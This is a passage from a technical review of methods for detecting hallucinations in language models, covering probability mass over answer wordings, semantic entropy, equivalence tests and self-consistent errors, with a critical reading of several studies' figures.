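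To check that competition between wordings was the cause, the researchers reversed a test about causes and effects. In the original, a model has to decide whether a bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 AM. In the reversed version, each possible cause comes first and the model scores the same ending, "the bar closed", so there is only one wording to score. The scores for "3 AM" and "3:30 AM" had differed greatly in the original order, but this difference disappeared in the reversed version.

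Holtzman and colleagues conclude that the competition is the main reason for the poor results of plain probabilities, but their figures are less conclusive. Reversing the test improved the accuracy of plain probabilities in four of eight model sizes, left it unchanged in one and lowered it in three, including the largest, where it fell from 85.2 to 83.6 per cent. However, the reversed sentences are less natural, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

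*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a condition under which the competition cannot change the result. If the total probability of all strings that are not among the options is smaller than the gap between the two leading options, the winner would stay the same even if all of that probability belonged to the runner-up. If a test about Ilse offers only "She died in 2016" (0.40) and "She is still working" (0.25), the gap is 0.15 and the unlisted strings have 0.35, so the competition could change the result. Here it does, because both unlisted strings mean that she is alive.

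### Probability on the right answer

In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of error in 18 open models from the Qwen and Llama families, ranging from 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. Nine were base models, which have had only their initial training on text. The other nine were instruction-tuned, meaning their developers had trained them further to follow requests. Each model answered 3,000 short factual questions with greedy decoding.

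They define a concept as the set of all completions that give the same answer. The probability mass on a concept c is the sum of the probabilities of the tokens that can begin one of those completions:

P_mass(c) = Σ P(v), for all first tokens v of c

The question sets list the accepted answers, usually 5 to 20 per question. Yeom and colleagues added variants with different capitalization and spacing, and took the first token of each. Instruction-tuned models answer short questions directly, so the probabilities at the first position show how likely the right answer was when the model began to write.

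In the main illustration, the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The token "Saint" has a probability of 0.244, "C" has 0.131 and "St" has 0.115. These add up to 0.490. The total given for the concept is 0.501, so other accepted forms presumably supply the remaining 0.011. The token "Mos", which can begin "Moscow", has a probability of 0.312. This is lower than the concept's total but higher than the probability of any single form, so greedy decoding picks "Mos".

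Yeom and colleagues call a wrong answer a commitment failure if the right concept had a mass of at least 0.2 when the model committed itself. They divide these failures according to whether the first token already belonged to a different answer or the text went wrong later. For six of the nine instruction-tuned models the counts were:

| Model | Wrong answers | Commitment failures | Wrong from the first token | Wrong later |
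|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 2,751 | 453 (16%) | 81 | 372 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 2,117 | 667 (32%) | 128 | 539 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1,908 | 777 (41%) | 114 | 663 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,559 | 401 (16%) | 84 | 317 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,018 | 657 (33%) | 178 | 479 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,659 | 780 (47%) | 170 | 610 |

Larger models made fewer errors, but in a larger share of those errors, the model seemed capable of giving the right answer. This share also grew with model size when Yeom and colleagues moved the threshold to 0.1, 0.3 or 0.4. They infer that when larger models fail, they more often do so despite having the relevant knowledge.

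The last column makes that inference doubtful. About four in five commitment failures began with an acceptable token and went wrong afterwards. In one example, the right answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine". The measure counts the probability of "Adam" towards Adam Smith, though the model may already have been likely to write "Levine" next. The earlier "She has" example has the same problem. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish an "Adam" that was leading to Smith from one that was leading to Levine.

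Another of their examples is George Washington Carver, the agricultural scientist, in place of George Washington. This is puzzling because their marking accepts any response that contains a listed name, and "George Washington Carver" contains one. Conversely, their marking would count a correct answer as an error if its form were missing from the list. Both problems mostly affect failures after the first token. The clearer cases, where the model chose a first token that fits no accepted answer, make up 3 to 10 per cent of all errors by instruction-tuned models.

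### How often adding up would help

If these clearer cases occurred because probability was split between different wordings, adding up the probabilities before choosing should correct them. Yeom and colleagues tried this by grouping the 50 most likely tokens and picking the most likely group. In the instruction-tuned models, this corrected 2.4 per cent of the first-token failures for Llama 70B (about 4 of 170) and 1.8 per cent for Qwen 72B (about 2 of 114). The base versions did better, but the shares corrected were still small, at 5.7 and 6.7 per cent.

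Large instruction-tuned models hardly split probability between different wordings of an answer. When Qwen 72B failed at the first token, a median of 99.9 per cent of the probability on the right answer was on a single token. In Llama 70B, the median was 99 per cent. The wrong token had a median of 1.65 times the total probability of the right answer in Qwen and 1.45 times in Llama, so adding up wordings cannot reverse a lead of that kind.

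The median was 1.13 even in the smallest instruction-tuned models, so Saint Basil's Cathedral, where the rival had only 0.62 times the probability mass of the right answer, is an unusual case.

One of the paper's comparisons makes the splitting of probability among wordings look more important than it is. In Qwen3.5 9B, the likeliest wording of the right answer had an average probability of 0.26 in first-token failures and 0.78 in correct answers. The appendix puts the average total probability of the right answer, across its wordings, at about 0.26 and 0.79, although Yeom and colleagues present the two groups as having similar totals. Nearly all of the difference is therefore in the right answer's total probability rather than in how the model divided it.

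Instruction tuning clearly changes how much probability a model gives the wrong token. In first-token failures, the average probability of that token rose from 0.31 in the smallest instruction-tuned Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest, and from 0.33 to 0.49 in Llama. In the base models of the same sizes, it was mostly around 0.3. The rate of commitment failures differs much less between instruction-tuned and base models. It was 41 per cent in the instruction-tuned Qwen 72B and 42 per cent in its base version, and 47 per cent in the instruction-tuned Llama 70B and 40 per cent in its base version. Most of the smaller Qwen base models had almost no commitment failures, but they tend to open with blank lines, so the first position reveals little about their answers.

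Calculating the mass requires the right answer in advance, so the measure can help diagnose a known error but can't warn a reader about an unknown one. The paper reports AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.94 for it in instruction-tuned models, which are not comparable with the scores of methods that work without the answer. Someone who knows that Ilse is alive can calculate that the model from the earlier sections put 0.04 on "still working", which is well below 0.2, so split wording did not cause the error. Someone who doesn't know can still group the wordings, but will learn only that the model puts more probability on her being dead.

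The findings are also limited to short answers. For questions that Qwen3.5 9B answered in full sentences, the main text reports an average probability mass of 0.77 on the right concept at the point where the model named a wrong one. An appendix on what appears to be the same experiment describes that mass as close to zero throughout wrong answers. These results conflict, so it is unclear which, if either, is typical of full-sentence answers such as the reply about Ilse.

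### Probability outside every listed meaning

The sums for Ilse assume that every answer says she is dead or working. Real models also produce refusals, vague remarks and answers to other questions. Dixon puts these in a separate category called "unexpressed". In his clinical example, phrases for an urgent state have a probability of 0.60, those for routine follow-up have 0.25, those for insufficient information have 0.10 and everything else has 0.05. To compare the three listed states, he divides each probability by their total, 0.95, which raises the figure for the urgent state to 0.63. He keeps the 0.05 separate.

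The separate figure matters more when it is large. Suppose a third model outputs a report of Ilse's death with probability 0.24, a claim that she is working with probability 0.01, and a reply that it has no information about her with the remaining 0.75. The two claims total 0.25, so the death gets 0.24/0.25 = 0.96, as before. CCP would also return 0.96 if its classifier labelled the no-information replies neutral. A checker who saw only 0.96 couldn't distinguish a model that nearly always reports the death from one that gives no information three times in four.

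Low coverage also magnifies errors. Dixon proves that if e is the total error in grouping the phrases and measuring their probabilities, and m is the probability that the listed meanings cover, then the errors in the final probabilities add up to at most 2e/m, provided e is smaller than m. With e = 0.03, this limit is 0.06 at full coverage and 0.24 at a coverage of 0.25. When there are two claims, each probability can be off by up to half the limit. The 0.96 for Ilse's death could therefore be wrong by up to 0.03 at full coverage and up to 0.12 at a coverage of 0.25.

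The checker may never have received part of the leftover probability, because some services return only the most likely tokens. Dixon insists on treating the probability of a missing phrase as unknown rather than zero. If the probabilities returned for Ilse are 0.86 for her death and 0.04 for her working, the remaining 0.10 could belong to either claim or to neither. The probability of the death claim is then between 0.86 and 0.96.

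Dixon tested his method on two small OpenAI models with 520 constructed scenarios, in which the correct probabilities of three possible states were known exactly. He limited the responses to three codes, which left almost no room for differences in wording. The entropy of the models' probabilities still had almost no correlation with the entropy of the correct ones (about −0.001). After he fitted a correction on some of the scenarios, the correlation was 0.742. Removing differences in wording was therefore not enough to make the models' uncertainty match the real uncertainty. The codes covered more than 99.9999 per cent of the probability, so the experiment hardly tested the unexpressed category, and Dixon makes no claim about unrestricted text.

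A second test used 200 short market commentaries with hand-checked labels. The state whose phrases had the highest total probability matched the label in 88.5 per cent of cases. When the same model instead wrote out a probability for each state, the most probable state matched in 81.5 per cent. Adding up the probabilities of phrases thus seems to preserve information that a model loses when it states its confidence in numbers, although the gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 13 percentage points.

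The sums still depend on the prompt. In a smaller test with the constructed scenarios, the estimates stayed within a set margin when the prompt was reworded in 94 per cent of cases for one model and in all cases for the other. Putting the evidence before the definitions of the states reduced these figures to 71 and 81 per cent. Averaging five measurements of each scenario left at least 98 per cent of the squared error. Averaging would not remove a mistake in the grouping of phrases either, since every repetition uses the same groups.

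## Sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning

A checker can measure uncertainty about meaning without token probabilities by asking the model the same question several times. Some answers will differ only in wording, so the checker groups those that make the same claim and computes the entropy over the groups. This measure, which Kuhn and colleagues named semantic entropy, estimates the entropy over meanings from the earlier sections.

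### The procedure

1. Ask the model the same question several times, usually ten, starting afresh each time.
2. Put the first answer in a group of its own.
3. Compare the next answer with the first member of each existing group. Two answers match if each entails the other, which means that neither can be true while the other is false.
4. Add the answer to the group it matches, or start a new group if it matches none. Continue until every answer is in a group.
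5. Work out each group's share of the answers and compute the entropy of the shares.

Suppose ten answers about Ilse contain "She died in 2016" five times, "She passed away in 2016" three times and "She has been dead since 2016" twice. The entropy over wordings is 0.500 + 0.521 + 0.464 = 1.49 bits. All ten answers entail one another, so they form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy over meanings is 0.

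If ten answers about her birth year give 1958 and 1961 three times each and 1963 and 1966 twice each, grouping them by meaning leaves the four years separate, so the entropy is 1.97 bits both before and after grouping.

Ten answers make 45 pairs, but comparing each new answer with only one member of each existing group avoids most of the comparisons. The answers about Ilse's death need nine, because all of them match the first.

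### Counting answers or adding their probabilities

The procedure above counts answers. Farquhar and colleagues call this version discrete semantic entropy, and developed it because GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time. The other version adds up the probabilities of each distinct sentence in a group. If the ten answers include all four sentences about Ilse, the groups have probabilities of 0.96 and 0.04 and the entropy is 0.24 bits, however often each sentence came up. Counting would give 0.47 bits if "She is still working" came up once and 0.72 if it came up twice.

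The formula for the probability version changed between the two papers. Kuhn and colleagues averaged −log p over the groups, giving each the same weight. For Ilse, that would be (0.059 + 4.644)/2 = 2.35 bits, although the entropy of two alternatives is at most 1 bit. They describe the average as unbiased, but it would be unbiased only if each group counted as often as the model produces it. Farquhar and colleagues weighted each group by its probability, as in the ordinary entropy formula.

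Farquhar and colleagues also adjust for length. A long sentence has a lower probability than a short one because it has more tokens, so they average the log-probabilities of the tokens instead of adding them. This pulls the probabilities of different answers closer together. For Ilse, "She died in 2016" becomes 0.45^(1/4) = 0.82 and "She is still working" becomes 0.04^(1/4) = 0.45. After rescaling, the true answer's share rises from 0.04 to 0.16, and the entropy rises from 0.24 to 0.63 bits. They concede that the adjustment has little theoretical justification, though it has worked in practice. They found that the counting version, which doesn't need the adjustment, performs about as well.

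### Results on short questions

Kuhn and colleagues tested the measure on Meta's OPT models, using about 8,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and about as many reading-comprehension questions from CoQA. With ten answers per question from the 30-billion-parameter model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Length-adjusted entropy over wordings had AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.75.

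Counting the groups also worked fairly well. On TriviaQA the model's ten answers fell into 3.9 groups on average when its main answer was wrong and 1.9 when it was right, and this count alone had an AUROC of 0.79.

Farquhar and colleagues found a larger advantage, the 0.790 against 0.691 reported earlier. They used six models and five sets of questions, with 400 test questions from each set, and told the models to answer in one brief but complete sentence. The TriviaQA answers in the first study were mostly a few words long, which left less variation in wording to remove and probably explains part of the difference. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, asking the model whether its own answer was true gave an AUROC of 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal state gave 0.687.

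### What ten answers can miss

A sample of ten answers leaves out "She is still working" about two times in three (0.96^10 = 0.66). All ten answers then report Ilse's death, and the checker's entropy is 0. The last column below gives the highest probability another meaning could have and still be missing from one sample in twenty.

| Answers sampled | Chance of missing an alternative with probability 0.04 | Alternative missed one time in twenty |
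|---|---|---|
| 5 | 82% | 0.45 |
| 10 | 66% | 0.26 |
| 20 | 44% | 0.14 |
| 100 | 2% | 0.03 |

Ten matching answers are therefore weak evidence that the model has settled on one claim.

These figures assume that the sampler can draw any token. Many systems use top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches p and discards the rest. Farquhar and colleagues set p to 0.9. After "She", the words "died", "passed" and "has" have a combined probability of 0.96, so at that setting the sampler would discard "is" and never produce the true answer, however many answers it drew. A checker looking for rare alternatives should turn top-p sampling off if the provider allows it.

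Temperature has a similar effect. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at 0.5, where the answers varied enough to reveal disagreement but were still mostly sensible. At that temperature the probability of "She is still working" falls to about 0.005, and 96 per cent of ten-answer samples would not include it.

Small samples also make the entropy estimate too low on average. With unrestricted sampling at temperature 1, the counting version applied to ten answers about Ilse would average 0.17 bits over many repetitions, while the true value is 0.24 bits. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found the same tendency in real models by comparing the counting version on 5 to 100 answers with the probability version on 100.

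*SENECA* (2026) proposes a correction that estimates how much probability belongs to meanings that have not yet appeared, and reports better accuracy on small samples from 72 distributions. But no correction can distinguish a missing probability of 0 from one of 0.04 using only ten identical answers. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* notes that its adjusted estimates can also be much too high when a very rare meaning happens to turn up early. One "still working" among ten answers about Ilse gives an estimate of 0.47 bits, about twice the true value, so a correction that raised it would increase the error.

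Even so, researchers see little benefit from larger samples. Kuhn and colleagues tried up to 20 answers and found no significant improvement beyond ten. On three models in *Anchor and Check* (2026), ten answers did no better than five. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and if a small sample lowers the entropy estimate a little for most questions, that order may hardly change. So five or ten answers can be enough to rank a thousand questions by risk but too few to determine how uncertain the model is about Ilse.

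### Deciding whether two answers mean the same

Errors in the equivalence test, which decides whether two answers mean the same thing, can greatly change the semantic entropy. If the test treated all three wordings of the answer about Ilse's death as different answers, the entropy would be 1.49 bits instead of 0. If it merged the four birth years, the entropy would be 0 instead of 1.97 bits.

Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a natural language inference model (or entailment model) like those used in claim-conditioned probability. They checked its decisions against 300 hand-labelled examples from each set of questions, and it was right in 93 per cent of cases on TriviaQA and 95 per cent on CoQA. At a temperature of 1.5, when many answers were nonsense, its accuracy fell to 61 per cent on 100 examples.

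Answers with different amounts of detail cause the most trouble. "She died in 2016" entails "She died", but the reverse does not hold, because she could have died in another year. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) states as a general rule that extra specificity leads to a neutral label rather than entailment. If eight answers about Ilse include the year and two don't, a strict test that requires entailment in both directions splits them into two groups, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits.

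Whether two answers that differ in detail belong in the same group depends on the question. "She died" and "She died in 2016" belong together if the question is whether Ilse is alive, but only the second answers the question of when she died. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some of its answers gave the year 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The test put these in separate groups, so semantic entropy wrongly flagged the answer, while entropy over wordings did not.

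"Paris" alone isn't a statement and can't entail anything, so Kuhn and colleagues put the question in front of each answer before comparing them. But *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) reports that labelling the two parts "Question" and "Answer" made an ordinary entailment model miss matches even between nearly identical answers, probably because its training data didn't use that format. Removing the labels and the question fixed this in that project.

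The same project had trouble with invented details. When asked for the capital of Australia, the model often answered Canberra but added false history or statistics that differed each time. The entailment test correctly found that the longer answers contained more information than the short ones, and the entropy rose almost to its maximum even though nearly all the answers agreed on the capital. Extracting a short answer from each response and comparing only those fixed the score, but the invented details then have to be checked separately.

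Grouping can also hide real disagreement by putting answers with different meanings together. *Functional Entropy* (2026) applied entailment models to computer code. For over 80 per cent of the Python and SQL tasks, the models put all the answers in a single group, and semantic entropy then did little better than chance. Comparing what the programs did, rather than their text, produced far more varied groups.

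Code is an extreme case, but wrong merges also happen with ordinary answers. *Anchor and Check* first grouped short answers only if they were identical apart from simple formatting, then tried a small entailment model instead. On two sets of trivia and search questions, the entailment model lowered the AUROC of every agreement-based method by 0.011 to 0.026. Of 200 merged pairs checked, 8 per cent were clearly wrong. These results come from one small model, but they suggest that a simple text comparison can work better for answers of one or two words.

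Errors can even make the result depend on the order of the answers. Suppose the test accepts "passed away" as equivalent to both "died" and "has been dead since", but rejects the match between "died" and "has been dead since". True equivalence would not allow this, but a classifier makes each decision separately. The same ten answers about Ilse then give three different results:

| First answer | Groups | Semantic entropy |
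|---|---|---|
| She passed away in 2016 | 10 | 0 |
| She died in 2016 | 8 and 2 | 0.72 |
| She has been dead since 2016 | 5 and 5 | 1.00 |

Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but say it caused no noticeable problem in their data. A checker with only ten answers can read them and correct the groups by hand.

### Training an equivalence test

Hoche and colleagues argue that the equivalence test limits these methods more than the formula applied afterwards does. They compared existing tests on pairs of answers whose relation they knew. Some tests used a sentence encoder, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. Others used an entailment model and averaged its probabilities for the two directions.

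| Pair of answers | Existing test | Mean score | Their trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct answer and a copy with the key fact changed | Sentence encoder | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| A correct and an incorrect answer with the same last four words | The language model's internal state | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| The shortest and longest correct answers to a question | Entailment model | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| A full sentence and the bare name it contains | Entailment model | 0.27 | 0.57 |

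The first two rows should have low scores and the last two high scores. In the first row, one answer credits *The Origin of Species* to Charles Darwin and the other to Alfred Wallace. The sentences are otherwise identical, so the sentence encoder scores them as very similar. "Ilse died in 2016" and "Konrad died in 2016" would presumably get a high score for the same reason. In the third row, one answer is "Charles Darwin" and the other adds the year of publication, so the first does not entail the second.

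To train a better test, Hoche and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer 3,160 questions ten times each. A larger model marked the answers against a reference. They kept the 1,720 questions that had at least two correct answers and one incorrect one, and trained a sentence encoder on sets of three: two correct answers, a and b, and an incorrect one, c. Each text included the question. With s as the similarity between two answers, the training minimized

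max(0, s(a, c) − s(a, b) + 0.2)

This is zero only if the similarity between the two correct answers exceeds the similarity between a and c by at least 0.2. All three texts share a topic and much of their wording, so the encoder has to pick out the part that answers the question.

The choice of incorrect answers mattered. One of the methods tested had an average AUROC of 0.759 with wrong answers to the same question, 0.705 with answers to unrelated questions and 0.650 with no incorrect answers. The untrained encoder scored 0.679. Leaving out the question during training and testing lowered the 0.759 to 0.742.

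They then put the encoder into existing uncertainty methods and tested them on six other models, three with questions about text and three with questions about images. Each model answered three sets of questions, giving 20 answers per question. The average AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.610 to 0.726, and that of the counting version rose from 0.612 to 0.724. Methods that use the similarities directly, without forming groups, reached about 0.76.

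Results improved in 120 of 126 comparisons. Three of the six exceptions involved a method that treats the answers as a network of similarities, tested on deliberately difficult image questions. The other three involved token entropy on HotpotQA.

For token entropy, the encoder weights tokens instead of comparing answers, giving more weight to tokens that contribute more to its representation of the answer. In 232 correct answers to TriviaQA, the token with the largest weight was part of the required answer 72 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for a token picked at random. Weighting the entropies raised the average AUROC from 0.640 to 0.678. But on HotpotQA, weighting lowered the AUROC for all three models, from 0.738 to 0.699 on average, so the claim in the paper's introduction that the weights strictly improve token-level methods is too strong. The weights also share SAR's weakness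 with words such as "passed", where a high weight amplifies the entropy that comes from a choice between synonyms.

The trained encoder helped most where the entailment model it replaced had failed badly. On WebQuestions, semantic entropy's score rose from 0.488, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.719, but on two of the image sets it rose by only about 0.03. Hoche and colleagues put no limit on the length of answers, which makes entailment harder to judge, and used a DeBERTa model as the baseline. Farquhar and colleagues had asked for one brief sentence and used GPT-3.5 to judge entailment, after finding that its judgments matched those of human raters well. A checker might therefore get part of the improvement without any training by asking for short answers and using a stronger model to judge entailment.

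However, the encoder is faster because it processes each answer once, while an entailment model has to process pairs. The time per question fell from 1.18 seconds to 0.03.

The similarity score is not very precise on individual pairs. Hoche and colleagues put two answers in the same group if their similarity is above 0.5. Contradictory answers with nearly identical wording averaged 0.45, and a full sentence paired with a bare name averaged 0.57, so many pairs probably fall on the wrong side of the threshold. A stricter threshold of 0.7 raised the counting version's result from 0.724 to 0.751, but Hoche and colleagues kept 0.5 in the main results to avoid tuning the method on the test questions.

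The encoder also groups false answers that agree. It gave two sentences naming Madrid as the capital of France a similarity of 0.98, as high as for two sentences naming Paris. An equivalence test should do this, so a better test will more reliably put ten false reports of Ilse's death into one group, and will lower the score of an error the checker is looking for.

### Checking the claims in a longer text

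Sampling whole biographies and comparing them would not work, because two biographies can agree on some claims and differ on others. Regenerating one sentence at a time doesn't work either, because it brings back the uncertainty about which claim to make next. The model may write about the person's family the first time and their profession the next. Farquhar and colleagues solve this by turning each claim into questions:

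1. A language model splits the text into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, it writes six questions that the claim could answer.
3. The original model answers each question three times, in as few words as possible.
4. For each question, the checker groups the three answers together with the original claim and computes the entropy.
5. The average over the six questions is the score of the claim.

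The researchers tested this on GPT-4 biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. They found 45 of the 150 claims in the biographies false. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, and a higher AUROC than a more elaborate version of that question which included the sampled answers. If a user discarded the most uncertain fifth of the claims, though, the elaborate question did slightly better on the rest. The sample is small, and the procedure takes a lot of computation because it generates 18 new answers for every claim.

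Farquhar and colleagues say that writing the questions is the main source of errors. For the claim that Ilse died in 2016, a question about the year of her death would be a bad choice because it assumes she is dead. The model might answer 2016 every time, even if it would say she is working when asked what she does now. Their instructions forbid questions that use specific facts from the claim, but they report that the resulting questions still sometimes miss obvious aspects of it.

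Including the original claim in the entropy also makes it possible to get the same value whether the new answers contradict the claim or mostly support it. If all three new answers say that Ilse is working, they contradict the claim that she has died. The groups then have three members and one, and the entropy is 0.81 bits. If two of the new answers report her death and one says she is working, most of them support the claim, but the group sizes and the entropy are the same. A checker should therefore also look at which group contains the claim.

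GPT-4 often refused to answer, and a set of refusals would look like complete agreement if they formed one group. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this by assigning the maximum uncertainty when more than half of the answers contain phrases such as "unknown" or "not available".

They also use a looser equivalence test here, with DeBERTa instead of GPT-3.5. Two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This puts "She died" and "She died in 2016" in the same group, which is correct when the question is whether she is alive. But it can also group answers that conflict. If "She died" is the first member of a group, "She died in 2016" and "She died in 2018" both match it, so they end up in the same group even though they disagree about the year.

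### Different answers from apparently certain tokens

Sampling several answers can reveal uncertainty that a single answer doesn't show, and an experiment with small models seems to be an example. In *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Mudgal (2026) gave multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions to models with at most about a billion parameters. If the semantic entropy of five answers exceeded a threshold, a larger model answered instead.

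In the main example, Qwen2.5 0.5B was asked to choose the best continuation of a text from options A to D. It chose D with a token entropy of 0.000 bits. Five sampled answers were D, A, B, D and C, which gives a semantic entropy of 0.529 + 3 × 0.464 = 1.922 bits. The correct answer was B, which the larger model chose. Mudgal concludes that the small model was certain of each token but uncertain of the answer.

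These two figures can't both describe the same distribution. Each letter is a different answer, so there are no differences in wording to remove, and the semantic entropy should about equal the token entropy at the letter. More generally, entropy over meanings can't exceed entropy over wordings. An average reported as 0.000 is less than 0.0005 bits per token, or at most about 0.06 bits for an answer of 128 tokens, the maximum allowed.

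The sampling settings make the result harder to explain. The paper reports a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95 for all experiments, and a probability above 0.999 for every token. At this top-p, the sampler would keep only that token at each position, so all five answers would be identical. Without top-p, at temperature 1 and with a probability of 0.999 for D, three or more of five draws would be another letter about once in 100 million tries, and a temperature of 0.7 would make this even rarer.

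The most likely explanation is that the two measurements come from different distributions. The program may have recorded the token probabilities after some setting had sharpened them, or used a different prompt for the five samples. The paper does not print its prompts, so the published settings aren't enough to tell. Researchers could settle this by recording the unmodified probabilities of A, B, C and D at the point where the model chooses, using the same prompt as for the samples.

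Other results in the paper also suggest a problem with the measurements. On WinoGrande, a test with two options, the same small model scored between 5 and 8 per cent and Llama 3.2 1B scored 0, though guessing would get about half right. The replies may not have been in the format the scoring program required. Each combination of models and test had only 20 to 50 questions, and the small Qwen model's score on the continuation task ranged from 15 to 35 per cent across pairings with different larger models, although the larger model played no part in that score.

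Passing uncertain questions to a larger model produced large gains in the experiment. With Qwen2.5 3B as the larger model, accuracy on the continuation task rose from 24 to 62 per cent. But a larger model could improve such low scores even if the program chose the questions at random, and the paper reports no comparison with random selection. The method also did not help Gemma 3 1B, which gave nearly the same answer every time. Its semantic entropy was therefore close to zero on all five tests, although between 35 and 60 per cent of its answers were wrong.

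## Why agreement among answers does not show that the claim is true

Suppose a checker asks ten times what happened to Ilse Tarnowick, and every answer is that she died in 2016. The semantic entropy is 0. If every rate of agreement between 0 and 1 was equally plausible beforehand, then by Laplace's rule of succession the chance that an eleventh answer agrees is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 92 per cent.

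That is a prediction about the model's next answer, and it says nothing about whether Ilse is dead. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) defines a model's confidence in a claim A in the same terms:

conf(A) = 1 − (sampled answers that contradict A)/(all sampled answers)

If the model answers nine times that she has died and once that she is working, the confidence score is 0.9 for the first claim and 0.1 for the second. Unlike entropy, this score shows which claim the model gives most often, but it still only compares the answers with one another.

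More samples don't help show that the claim is true, because they all come from the same model and the same prompt. If ten newspapers copy one mistaken obituary, the tenth adds no evidence to the first. In a thousand answers about Ilse, about 40 would say that she is working. The checker would then have a precise estimate of the model's 0.96 probability but would be no closer to knowing whether she is alive. If the model makes the same error every time, no number of samples will include a different answer.

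### Errors that recur in every sample

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call these self-consistent errors. For each question, they took the model's greedy answer and 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5. A wrong greedy answer counted as self-consistent if an entailment model judged all 16 answers equivalent, and as inconsistent otherwise. At that temperature, "She is still working" has a probability of about 0.005, so the false report of Ilse's death would count as self-consistent in about 93 per cent of attempts.

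In a test of nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors on science and trivia questions, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors. The counts don't show whether the same questions stayed wrong, since a larger model may correct some repeated errors and start repeating others that used to vary.

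Tan and colleagues then tested several detectors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They built one test set with only self-consistent errors and another with the same number of inconsistent errors, and added equally many correct answers to each. These are the average AUROCs over the four models and two sets of questions:

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
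| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe, trained on the other question set | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe, trained on the same question set | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Same-set probe plus a probe on a second model | 0.94 | 0.86 |

The result for semantic entropy follows largely from how the errors were chosen. If the samples agree on every wrong answer in the set, the entropy of those answers is close to 0, and correct answers can't have much lower entropy. The same selection makes semantic entropy look better on inconsistent errors. The results for the other detectors are more informative because those detectors don't compare samples.

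*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* suggests that token probabilities could in principle catch a consistent error if the model gives its own words a low probability. But when the answers agree in meaning, a low probability mostly reflects the choice of wording, as with "passed" in the answer about Ilse. An AUROC of 0.56 is about what one would expect from such a signal.

The probes did best, so a model's internal state seems to contain some information about these errors that its answers don't reveal. But training a probe requires answers already marked right or wrong. Each training set here contained only one kind of error, whereas a checker would face a mixture.

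For the last row, Tan and colleagues had a second model read the question and the first model's answer, and trained another probe on its internal state. They combined the two scores with a weight λ, chosen on separate validation data:

score = (1 − λ) × (score from the first model) + λ × (score from the second)

The researchers expected a second model to help detect repeated errors because different models often repeat different errors. When Qwen2.5 14B consistently gave the same wrong answer to a question, Llama 3.1 70B consistently gave that answer too in only 9.6 per cent of cases. But Llama is five times as large, so it may simply have known more of the answers.

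In their comparison, larger second models seemed to help considerably more. For science answers by Qwen2.5 7B, that model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter model raised it to 0.836 or 0.845, depending on the model family. Adding Llama 3.1 70B instead raised it to 0.879, with a λ of 0.85. Qwen2.5 72B raised it to 0.869 with a λ of 1, so the best combination ignored the 7B model's state.

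A checker without access to a model's internal states can compare the answers of several models. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* uses only text from a small group of models of similar size. It reports that these models disagree more on incorrect answers precisely when one model keeps giving the same answer. This comparison would help with Ilse unless the other models had also merged the two chemists into one person.

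### Errors on questions the model can answer

Tan and colleagues did not test whether a model could have answered correctly. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, studied only questions for which it could, in two stages:

1. They asked each question in a plain format after three worked examples, once with greedy decoding and five times at a temperature of 0.5. They kept the question only if all six answers were correct.
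2. They asked it again after a new introduction and one worked example, and looked for wrong greedy answers.

In one introduction, a child asks for help with a big school project. The other, which contains deliberate spelling mistakes, describes Alice and Bob, two students preparing for a hard test. Alice, the smarter of the two, asks the questions, and Bob tries his best. The model takes the role of Bob, who needs only half the marks to pass, so some of the wrong answers may be a form of role-play, which isn't a concern with the child's request.

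Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first token of the answer, the gap in probability between the two most likely first tokens, and the semantic entropy of ten answers sampled at a temperature of 1. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, using equal numbers of each. Between 10 and 40 per cent of the wrong answers were classed as certain.

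After the child's request, about 20 per cent of base Mistral 7B's errors had a first-token probability above 0.5. In the instruction-tuned version, about 20 per cent had a probability of 0.9 or more. Llama and Gemma models showed the same pattern, and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 made errors with as much certainty as the 9-billion version, or slightly more.

To test whether the high-certainty errors were random noise, the researchers compared the errors that followed each of the two introductions. The overlap is the number of errors that occurred after both introductions divided by the number that occurred after at least one. This table gives results for TriviaQA, with certainty measured by the first token. The error rates are calculated from the paper's counts for the child's request.

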